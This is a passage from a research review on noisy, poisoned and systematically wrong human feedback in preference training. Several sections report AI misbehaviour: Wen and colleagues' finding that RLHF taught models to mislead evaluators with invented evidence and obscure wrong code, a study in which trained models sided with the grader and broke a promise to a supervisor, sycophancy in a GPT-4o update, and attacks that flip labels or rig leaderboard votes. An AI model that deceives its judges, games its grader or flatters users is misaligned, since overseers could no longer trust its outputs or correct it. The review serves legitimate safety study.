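*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows why it is risky to reverse comparisons that look flipped. When the method used a language model's own reward gaps to flag suspicious labels, at most half of the flagged labels had actually been flipped. The method therefore reduces the weight of suspicious comparisons instead of reversing them, and a flipped comparison loses about three times as much weight as a clean one. The resulting policy beat one trained with ordinary DPO on unflipped labels, which again suggests that such methods do more than compensate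 for the flips.

### Flips that follow a pattern

Real raters make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives each comparison its own flip rate, the probability that its label is reversed. A small model predicts this rate from the two answers' lengths, how predictable their wording is, and their rewards. Training alternates between this model and the policy. If the predicted rate exceeds one half, the policy can learn from the opposite label.

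To test the method, Xu and colleagues scored every comparison with a randomly chosen formula based on the same kinds of features, then flipped the comparisons with the highest scores. They measured how often the trained model, Pythia 1B, picked the right answer on unflipped test comparisons.

| Dataset and method | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
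| UltraFeedback, corrected loss from 2024 | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| UltraFeedback, separate flip rates | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |
| HH_Golden, ordinary DPO | 98.9% | 83.5% | 58.6% |
| HH_Golden, corrected loss from 2024 | 96.8% | 87.8% | 56.8% |
| HH_Golden, separate flip rates | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.8% |

With 40% patterned flips, the correction for random flips did worse than no correction on both datasets, and worse than chance on UltraFeedback. The method with separate rates lost almost no accuracy on HH_Golden. Results were similar for a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, on UltraFeedback with 40% flips, where the method with separate rates reached 79% accuracy, compared with 65% for ordinary DPO.

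The test favours the new method in several ways. The flips came from the same type of formula that the method fits, although in these runs the method had access only to the lengths. Before flipping any UltraFeedback labels, the researchers removed about 30% of the comparisons because the two answers had similar scores, and real raters probably err most on those cases. In HH_Golden, the better and worse answers come from visibly different sources, so a reversed label is easy to recognise.

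The pattern also differs from a bias towards length. The method uses the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference, but not which answer is longer. It can therefore learn that raters become unreliable when the lengths differ greatly, but not that they favour the longer answer.

### Flips chosen to do damage

An attacker who corrupts feedback would flip the comparisons that matter most. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, studied a defender who knows only an upper limit on the number of flips. They analysed policies that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. For these policies, flipping a comparison shifts every training step by the same amount, proportional to the distance between the two answers' features. The defender can therefore calculate before training how much damage each flip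 would do, without knowing which comparisons an attacker has changed.

Yang and colleagues' simplest defence deletes as many comparisons as the attacker could have flipped, starting with the most dangerous. A softer version keeps every comparison but gives the dangerous ones less weight. They tested both on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit posts, with 48,000 (30%) flipped. They then measured the KL divergence between each resulting policy and the one that ordinary DPO learns from the unflipped data. When the flips fell on the most dangerous comparisons, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for the softer defence and 0.018 for deletion. But deletion was almost certain to do well in this test, because it removed exactly the comparisons that the attacker had flipped.

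A second attack chose its flips to steer the policy towards a particular target. With only a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the distance was 0.130. Deletion reduced this only to 0.118, and the softer defence to 0.123. The defences also depend on the assumed limit on flipped comparisons. If the attacker flips more than the defender expects, the guarantee no longer holds, and if the attacker flips fewer, the defender discards good data unnecessarily.

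Other theorems cover an attacker who sees the whole dataset and changes a share γ of it in any way, including the answers themselves. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, begin with a reward model that ignores the share γ of comparisons it finds least probable:

1. Fit the reward model to the data.
2. Drop the comparisons that fit worst.
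3. Refit the model to the rest, and repeat until it stops improving.

They then allow for the remaining uncertainty by choosing a policy that does well under every reward model close to this one.

How well this works depends on what the comparisons cover. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) summarises the known rates and extends them to several agents with different preferences. If the answers in the data differ enough along every combination of features (uniform coverage), the policy's loss is roughly proportional to γ. If the data cover only a good policy (or, with several agents, an equilibrium and each agent's possible departures from it), the best bound on the loss it reports grows as √γ. An earlier algorithm for a related condition achieved only γ^(1/4).

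| Changed share γ | Loss of order γ | Loss of order √γ | Loss of order γ^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The table leaves out constants, which can be large. For example, Mandal and colleagues' √γ bound contains a factor of d^1.5, which is about 32 with ten features. Collecting more comparisons does not reduce these losses, though it does shrink the error from random flips towards zero.

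Coverage matters because an attacker can concentrate his changes on one subject. If 1% of the company's comparisons involve simultaneous saves, he can rewrite all of them by changing 1% of the dataset. Honest raters with a shared blind spot do the same damage unintentionally. The uniform-coverage bound accounts for this by growing in inverse proportion to how well the data cover the least-covered direction, so it guarantees little about rare kinds of mistake.

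### Errors from a weak supervisor

Experimenters can also corrupt feedback by choosing a supervisor that isn't good enough for the task, instead of choosing which labels to reverse. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) describes experiments in which small language models supervised larger ones on school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. The small model supplied both the example answers for the first stage of training and the comparisons for the second. Its mistakes were systematic because they came from failures of reasoning, but the researchers could still measure the results against correct or reference answers.

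The larger model did better than its supervisor after learning from the flawed examples. DPO on the supervisor's comparisons then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the model worse. A weak penalty for moving away from the starting model let the larger model learn to exploit the supervisor's mistakes, while a strong one kept it too close to unlearn the errors in the examples. DPO did help when it used correct comparisons instead.

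Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the example answers:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the questions in the half it has not seen, so that it can't repeat memorised mistakes.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace up to 15% of the examples, starting with those where the supervisor is most confident that the new answer is better.
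5. Train a fresh model on the repaired examples, and begin the next round.

On school mathematics, with a 2-billion-parameter model supervising one with 7 billion, accuracy changed as follows:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO with the corrected loss from 2024 | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

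The corrected loss, which almost eliminated the harm from random flips in the film-review experiment, did not help against a supervisor's systematic errors. Refinement did better than DPO on all the tasks, though its gains were only a few percentage points. It needed the supervisor's comparisons, since replacing examples without them made the models worse.

Ye and colleagues repeated the test with online workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker described a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as an unmapped wood, and a worker later replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Refinement again improved the model more than DPO did. But the results most resembled those from the simulations with unreliable examples and reliable comparisons, so comparing the answers was probably fairly easy even under the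 time limit.

Refinement improves the examples only if the supervisor picks the better answer more often than not. Reviewers who can't see the simultaneous-save bug would replace correct but clumsy programs with tidy ones that lose data. The study also tested only DPO, so training a separate reward model might have given different results.

### Whose label it was

Most of these methods treat the data as a pile of anonymous comparisons. Unlike the Dawid-Skene method, they can't learn which raters to trust. Some newer methods can. *Efficient Bayesian Inference* (2025) estimates the quality of items and the reliability of raters together, and *Finding the Signal in the Spam* gives each crowd worker a competence c in the Bradley-Terry formula:

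P(A preferred to B) = σ(c × (R(A) − R(B))).

For a reward gap of 2, a worker with competence c = 1 picks the better answer 88% of the time, one with c = 0.5 picks it 73% of the time, and one with c = 0 chooses at random. A type of expectation-maximisation algorithm then estimates the workers' competence and the rewards together.

Knowing who gave each label can also help to separate mistakes from disagreement. *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that an algorithm that learns a single set of preferences can't distinguish legitimate disagreement from noise. If 30% of raters consistently prefer short answers, a correction for random flips treats their choices as errors. If each label were linked to its rater, the developer could see that the same people choose the short answer every time.

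A single competence level for each rater still doesn't capture how their knowledge varies by subject. The 2024 workshop proposal *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* suggests adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's answers are likely to match her true preferences, given her knowledge and judgement. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

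For the code reviewers, such a model could set c close to zero for comparisons that involve simultaneous saves, and the reward model would have to score those programs using what it had learned from other comparisons. But the developer would first have to know that reviewers can't judge these programs. She can't learn this from the comparisons alone, because a negative c and a lower reward for the bug would explain them equally well, the same mirror-image ambiguity as in the Dawid-Skene method.

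## Experiments with human judges

Real people may make mistakes that no researcher would think to simulate. Experimenters study these mistakes by comparing people's judgements of AI answers with an answer key, as Bowman and colleagues did in their test of sandwiching. Some judges work alone, while others get help, such as a conversation with a chatbot or a list of web sources.

The theorems depend not only on how often people are wrong, but also on how often they are wrong about the same items. If two people are each wrong on a share e of the items, the correlation between their errors is

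ρ = (share of items both get wrong − e²) / (e × (1 − e)).

Two independent judges who are each wrong 25% of the time are both wrong on about 6% of items. If two judges with the same error rate are both wrong on 16%, ρ is about 0.5, and even an unlimited crowd of such judges is worth only about two independent ones. An experimenter can calculate ρ whenever several people judge the same items. Most studies focus on average accuracy, but some of their other figures allow a rough estimate of ρ.

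AI assistance can raise ρ without changing judges' average accuracy. If every judge copies an AI system that is right 75% of the time, each judge is also right 75% of the time, but a majority vote of a thousand judges is no more accurate than a single judge.

### People who defer to the model

In the 2022 experiments by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a language model scored higher than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts to find out why. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. They did best when they sent none. If questioning the model had exposed its mistakes, longer conversations should have helped, although harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

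Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows 30% of the answers and the model is right on 70% of questions, whether or not she knows the answer. Together they get 79% right (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), even if she never spots a mistake in the model's reasoning. This advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question she can. The explanation doesn't fit the questions about long stories, where message counts and accuracy were unrelated. Participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story, so they rarely knew the answer.

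The researchers then ran a study with questions that few participants could answer alone, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban (an invented language). Each of 192 online participants answered four two-option questions before and after discussing them with GPT-3.5, spending about seven minutes on each question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying its answers.

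Accuracy can be calculated separately for right and wrong guesses because GPT-3.5's initial guess was wrong on exactly one of each participant's four questions, or 192 questions in all. Recchia and colleagues found that participants still answered 72 of these correctly. Accuracy was therefore 38% when the model's guess was wrong and about 82% when it was right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. Looking for contradictions would not work against a model that gives consistent wrong answers.

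Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both options. Compared with the other half, they moved less towards the model's guess and were more accurate when that guess was wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, a difference that could be due to chance. A possible £6 bonus for good questioning had no measurable effect.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

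The main study gave judges much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions on the same four subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants stated how likely each option was to be correct, read an answer by GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online without using chatbots. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

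The list didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those who didn't were right 74% of the time, and the two groups did about equally well on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Subject experts thought only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

In both groups, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern among the later participants, who earned $15 for every correct answer. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

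Some of this rise in confidence may be reasonable. If GPT-4 is right 75% of the time and 20 minutes of research exposes 30% of its mistakes, a judge who finds nothing against an answer should raise her confidence from 75% to 81%. She should do so even when the answer is wrong, since she can't tell that it is. For a developer who combines many judgements, though, it makes little difference whether the judges are biased or just unable to find the evidence, because either way they tend to approve the same wrong answers.

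The spread of scores suggests how much the judges' errors overlapped. In the group without research questions, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 4 percentage points. If everyone had a 74% chance on every question, luck alone would produce a spread of 6.3 points. Scores can be closer together than that if nearly everyone gets some questions right and nearly everyone gets others wrong. In that case,

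ρ ≥ 1 − 48 × 0.04² / (0.74 × 0.26),

which is about 0.6, or between 0.5 and 0.7 allowing for rounding. No crowd of such judges would then be worth more than about two independent ones. (The formula gives a minimum because differences in skill also widen the spread.) In the group with research questions the spread was 6 points, and the minimum is only about 0.1, so for them the calculation says little.

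Ten more people answered the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. Their average accuracy was 73%, almost the same as in the other groups, but their scores had a spread of 12 points. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main study, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but GPT-4's answers seem to have moved the accuracy of both weak and strong judges towards GPT-4's own 75%, an effect that comparing the groups' averages would not reveal.

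Recchia and colleagues tested simple kinds of help, using lay judges and models that are now old. They did not test a full debate, and they say their results provide little evidence about stronger methods.

### Sending people the cases an AI rater doubts

If people copy an AI system's verdicts, one remedy is to ask them only about cases where the system is likely to be wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried this on a realistic task, checking whether single sentences from the company's chatbot Gemini were factually accurate. They built an AI rater that searches the web, quotes evidence and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the rater's confidence.

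The AI rater was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while a single online participant was right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, a majority vote of people did better. The researchers therefore let people decide those sentences and kept the AI rater's verdict on the others.

| Who decided | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 doubtful ones |
|---|---|---|
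| Majority vote of people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI rater | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI rater, with people deciding the doubtful cases | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI rater's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

The effect of the AI's help depended on what people saw. On the doubtful sentences, when the AI rater was right, people without help were right 71% of the time, compared with 79% for people who saw only search results and quoted evidence and about 85% for people who also saw the AI rater's reasoning and verdict. When the AI rater was wrong, people who saw its reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than people without help, but people who saw only the search results and evidence did no worse. This fits Recchia and colleagues' finding that people tend to accept a verdict once they have seen it.

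Some of the improvement in the last row of the table may come from practice, because the people who saw the evidence took part later. When Jain and colleagues compared individual judges at the same time, evidence raised accuracy by only 4 points, from 69.3% to 73.3%. By a third round, people without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, and evidence no longer made a measurable difference. Showing people the full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

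People's errors seem to have overlapped here too. Each sentence had about 5.5 ratings, and the majority vote was correct on 80.6% of sentences. Five independent judges who are each right 75.1% of the time would produce a correct majority on about 90%. Part of the shortfall could be because the researchers counted every tie as "inaccurate", but most of it probably reflects sentences that many people found hard or misjudged in the same way.

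The method also can't correct mistakes that the AI rater makes confidently. Based on the accuracies in the table, the AI rater was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that people never saw. People with evidence got about 43 of the doubtful sentences wrong, so about three quarters of the remaining errors were among the AI rater's confident verdicts. Checking a random sample of those verdicts would at least show how common such errors are.

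### Training a model on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes judges err more often because it selects for outputs they overrate, which the studies above did not test. People judged the same kind of model before and after training.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. Each task had 250 questions.

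For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model using a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments, and another using a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated one by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose two because evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

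A false positive is a wrong output that an evaluator approves. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues counted false positives only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | False positives before | False positives after | All errors before | All errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
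| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The evaluators' false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task with the first reward model and by 18.3 points on the programming task. Their approval rate rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In the programming task, wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

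The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading experiments and for 90% in programming, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. This doesn't show that the same outputs fooled everyone, but Wen and colleagues also measured agreement between evaluators to check their imitation reward. Two evaluators' ratings of programs correlated at 0.63, while ratings correlated with the truth at only 0.49.

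If the truth were all that linked two evaluators, the correlation between them would be 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Removing that part leaves

(0.63 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.51

as the correlation between two people who judge programs that are all correct or all wrong. Assuming that the published figures describe single ratings, this again means that no crowd would be worth more than about two independent judges.

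The likely reason is that evaluators write similar tests. Passing the two easiest tests correlated at 0.59 with an evaluator's rating, so it predicted that rating almost as well as another evaluator's rating did. Evaluators who try only small, ordinary inputs will all miss a bug that appears with large ones, just as reviewers who test one customer at a time will all miss the simultaneous-save bug.

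### Missing text in the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) first tried to extend this work. When they repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, on about 98% of questions.

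They traced this to two problems in the code. First, the training program cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 480. GPT-4o judged that at least 86% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the question, so the model in training could only guess in most cases. Second, the reward model received none of the story, so it could only judge how persuasive an argument sounded.

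Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, which required a newer model with a longer context window, Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the model reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to 50%. They found no sign that the model was learning to exploit the reward model in this corrected experiment.

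A third run kept the new model and instructions but removed the story text again. Accuracy no longer fell, but it stayed near chance, which shows how much the full stories had helped. This weakens their claim that the missing text fully explains the original pattern, since the other changes were enough to stop the decline. The result also doesn't show that such a model would be harmless. Wen and colleagues mainly found that approval rose while accuracy stayed flat. Testing whether that still happens would require a new study with human judges, which Chandna and colleagues did not run.

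The original researchers replied that they had chosen the flawed supervision deliberately. Real evaluators often lack the time to read long sources, so they used a reward model without the story to imitate them. They added that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. They consider intention a matter of degree and maintain that their experiment still illustrates unintended deception. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper never mentioned these choices, and that judges in the earlier work it followed had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

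The reply is more convincing about the evaluators than about the model. Scalable oversight concerns models that know more than their judges, but in the original reading experiment the model usually had no way to know the answer. The results therefore mainly show what happens when a developer rewards a model for bluffing, not whether a model that could learn to be right would learn to mislead instead.

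The programming result is better supported, but the evidence is still thin. It comes from ten students and one small model, and the rise in the students' error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The experiment also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the experiment.

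The finding that evaluators approved more of the trained models' wrong outputs also stands. Both sides agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and Chandna and colleagues add that this has already happened in released products trained on users' feedback. The evidence does not support the claim that ordinary training on paid raters' judgements has this effect on reading tasks, or that the effect is as large as 24 points.

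### Models that follow the grader

It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether training has taught it to pursue approval for its own sake, because a model that aims to help its users and one that pursues a high score act identically as long as the scoring process, or grader, rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

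The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader prefers, say, single quotation marks in code and that users prefer double ones. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks. If R is the share of programs with single quotation marks, the measure is

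log-odds of R (grader wants single, users want double) − log-odds of R (grader wants double, users want single).

A positive result means that the model favours the grader over users. The method puts the two in conflict because a model told only about the grader might respond as if users wanted the same thing. It gave the expected answer for most models that the researchers had trained to please a known party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

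They applied it to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, models from later stages favored the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the conflict was between two of the other parties, the results changed much less across stages. The trend toward favoring the grader was strong on some tasks, but weaker and mixed on two of the four main sets.

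A second experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

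In both cases the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late model's honesty therefore depended mostly on what it predicted would score well. Højmark and colleagues found a similar gap in a test where the model could falsify a report.

This study's results bear on whether training pushes a system towards its grader's mistakes. They don't show how often people err or whether they err together, because the grader was automated and no human judges took part. A model that follows the grader's preferences has a reason to exploit any error it can predict, and errors that most raters share are easier to predict than one rater's slip. The trend from stage to stage comes from a single training run, although two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, also sided more with the grader after training that taught them to cheat on tests. Højmark and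 colleagues did not test whether a model trained on human approval would follow its raters in the same way.

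## Observations of feedback in deployed systems

Companies that pay people to judge work rarely have correct answers to check those judgments against. They can measure how often raters agree, though, and dataset and benchmark documentation usually reports this figure.

### How often raters agree

How often raters agree depends heavily on how much judgment the question requires. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, gives raters objective requirements to check, such as whether a computed value falls within a stated tolerance. Any two experts gave the same pass-or-fail verdict 99.8% of the time.

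Raters agree much less when they judge which of two answers is better. For *SocialArena* (2026), a test of AI models' social intelligence, three annotators chose among four labels for each item. All three agreed on 39% of items and two agreed on another 53%, so any two annotators agreed about 57% of the time. *SocialArena* calls this highly consistent because random guessing would produce full agreement on only 6% of items. More time and expertise may help. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of real work products, experts in the relevant occupation spent over an hour on each comparison and agreed 71% of the time. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, human agreement approached 80% on 300 samples.

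Some of this disagreement arises because individual raters are inconsistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. A rater with a fixed preference who reports it correctly 80% of the time would repeat their choice at that rate (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Two such raters with identical preferences would also agree 68% of the time. Ten people are a small sample, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found in two existing datasets that the typical annotator routinely treats similar prompts inconsistently. If these inconsistencies are random, extra ratings can average them out.

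Published agreement figures can also be high because researchers discarded data on which raters disagreed. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They had collected three to five ratings per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped comparisons where even those three differed widely. If five people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least three would always agree, so keeping the three closest ratings would produce perfect agreement from random answers. The effect is weaker on the six-point scale used in the study, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the filtering contributes to their figure. *Omni-Reward* (2025) similarly removed 15% of its samples because the annotators could not reach consensus.

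When OpenAI built InstructGPT in 2022, it used agreement with its researchers to choose raters. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), agreeing less than 75% of the time counted against a candidate. Such a test screens out careless people, but it also favours candidates who share the researchers' blind spots.

### Agreement without accuracy or independence

Suppose two raters each pick the better answer with probability a, and their errors have correlation ρ. Kleindessner and Awasthi's formula for agreement then becomes

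chance of agreement = 1 − 2 × a × (1 − a) × (1 − ρ).

If every comparison has a right answer, GDPval's 71% is compatible with each row of this table:

| Correlation between errors ρ | Accuracy of each rater | Independent raters that an unlimited crowd is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | unlimited |
| 0.2 | 76% | 5 |
| 0.4 | 59% | 2.5 |
| 0.42 | 50% | 2.4 |

A developer would need the true answers to know which row of the table applies to her. Experiments with an answer key gave rough estimates of around 0.5, closer to the bottom of the table than to the top.

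The same doubt applies to AI raters. In the TaP samples, AI models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. The models may be more accurate, or they may have learned the same biases from similar training data.

Comparing different groups of raters can reveal some shared habits. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. The two experts disagreed with each other on half the pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the groups named opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

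Ordinary inconsistency could explain these reversals, which Jha takes as evidence that it matters whom a developer hires. Even if all four raters had the same preference and each reported it correctly 80% of the time, the two groups would name opposite winners in about 11% of the cases where both were unanimous. The models' win rates are better evidence of a real difference. Replacing experts with crowd workers typically shifted a model's win rate by 1.9 percentage points, roughly twice what chance would produce with this many comparisons.

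Wang and colleagues also noticed that annotators hired through Scale AI mostly gave strong verdicts, while those hired through another company, Translated, more often called one answer only slightly better. The two groups judged different kinds of task, so the suppliers' training may not be the cause of the difference.

Few datasets allow even this much analysis. Of the four Jha examined, one had only one person rate each conversation, and another published only combined scores without identifying the raters. AI companies publish even less about the individual raters behind their commercial models, so outsiders can't check whether the same people keep making the same mistakes.

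### Paid raters who use AI

Raters who consult a chatbot lose some of their independence. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) repeated an earlier task in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk summarised abstracts. They recorded keystrokes, which can show whether someone typed or pasted a text, and trained a classifier to recognise AI-written summaries. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

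That range includes a point at which majority voting can stop correcting a chatbot's mistakes. Suppose a share x of a very large crowd copies one chatbot, the rest judge independently, and everyone, including the chatbot, is right 80% of the time. When the chatbot is wrong, the share of correct votes is (1 − x) × 0.8, which falls below half once x passes 37.5%. At x = 33%, 54% of the votes are correct and the majority overrules the chatbot, but at x = 46% only 43% are correct and the majority repeats all of the chatbot's mistakes.

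Summarizing is unusually easy to hand to a chatbot, and Veselovsky and colleagues caution that their estimate may not carry over to other tasks. Picking the better of two answers takes less effort, so raters have less to gain by cheating. But chatbots are now far better and more familiar than they were in 2023.

Newer evidence comes from reporting, which can establish that some raters cheat but not how many. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media article, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said that colleagues had been fired for using AI, and one described "tons" of such cases in a group of thousands. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said that its contracts prohibit language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches using them.

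Raters who use chatbots are hard to catch. The instructions forbid reviewers to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and tell them to look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. These signs help with written answers, but a rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better, waits a few minutes and explains the choice in her own words would show none of them. So if reviewers' suspicions are usually right, the number of dismissals is a lower bound on the number of raters who cheat.

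### Spam and sabotage

Other raters make little attempt to look honest. Scale AI's Bulba Experts programme was supposed to provide specialists to train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with "spam", including gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT models, according to internal documents reported by the magazine Inc and relayed by Futurism. Such documents record what managers noticed, so the problem could be larger.

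Some research papers report how much rater data they discard. Memory-Aware Reward Modeling excluded 151 of 972 judgements (16%) for reasons that included failed attention checks and other abnormal behaviour. Some of the excluded judgements were only incomplete, so 16% is not a fraud rate. Attention checks also miss raters who read the instructions and then answer carelessly.

One contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox that they deliberately sabotaged their ratings by either choosing answers at random or picking the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating. That would be true if many people rated each comparison and the developer took a majority vote, but if only one person rates a comparison, there are no other ratings to correct a bad one.

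### Rigged votes on a leaderboard

Public leaderboards are open to the same kind of manipulation, with a clearer motive. On Chatbot Arena, visitors vote for the better of two answers from unnamed AI models, and the site ranks the models by these votes. Developers use the ranking in their marketing. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested how easily someone could raise a chosen model's rank. The researchers ran their attacks on a copy built from about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models to avoid corrupting the real ranking.

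The obvious attack is to wait for the chosen model to appear and vote for it, but it would appear in only about one in 65 pairs if the site picked pairs at random. A better attack also uses votes between other models. The scoring formula links all the models, so a vote that lowers a close rival's score can move the chosen model up even when the chosen model isn't in the comparison. With this method, a few hundred new votes were enough to raise a model's rank, and 500 votes would be only 0.03% of the total. The researchers also tested several defences and concluded that the site needed stronger ones.

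The simulation measures how vulnerable the ranking is to rigging, not how often anyone has rigged it. The ranking is vulnerable partly because many models have nearly equal scores. Jha found the same weakness without any rigging. Switching from expert to crowd labels left the order of six models unchanged, but he calculated that a shift of the same size would change the order of ten models with 86% probability and of twenty models almost certainly.

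### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Feedback can also mislead a developer even when every rater is sincere. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

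OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

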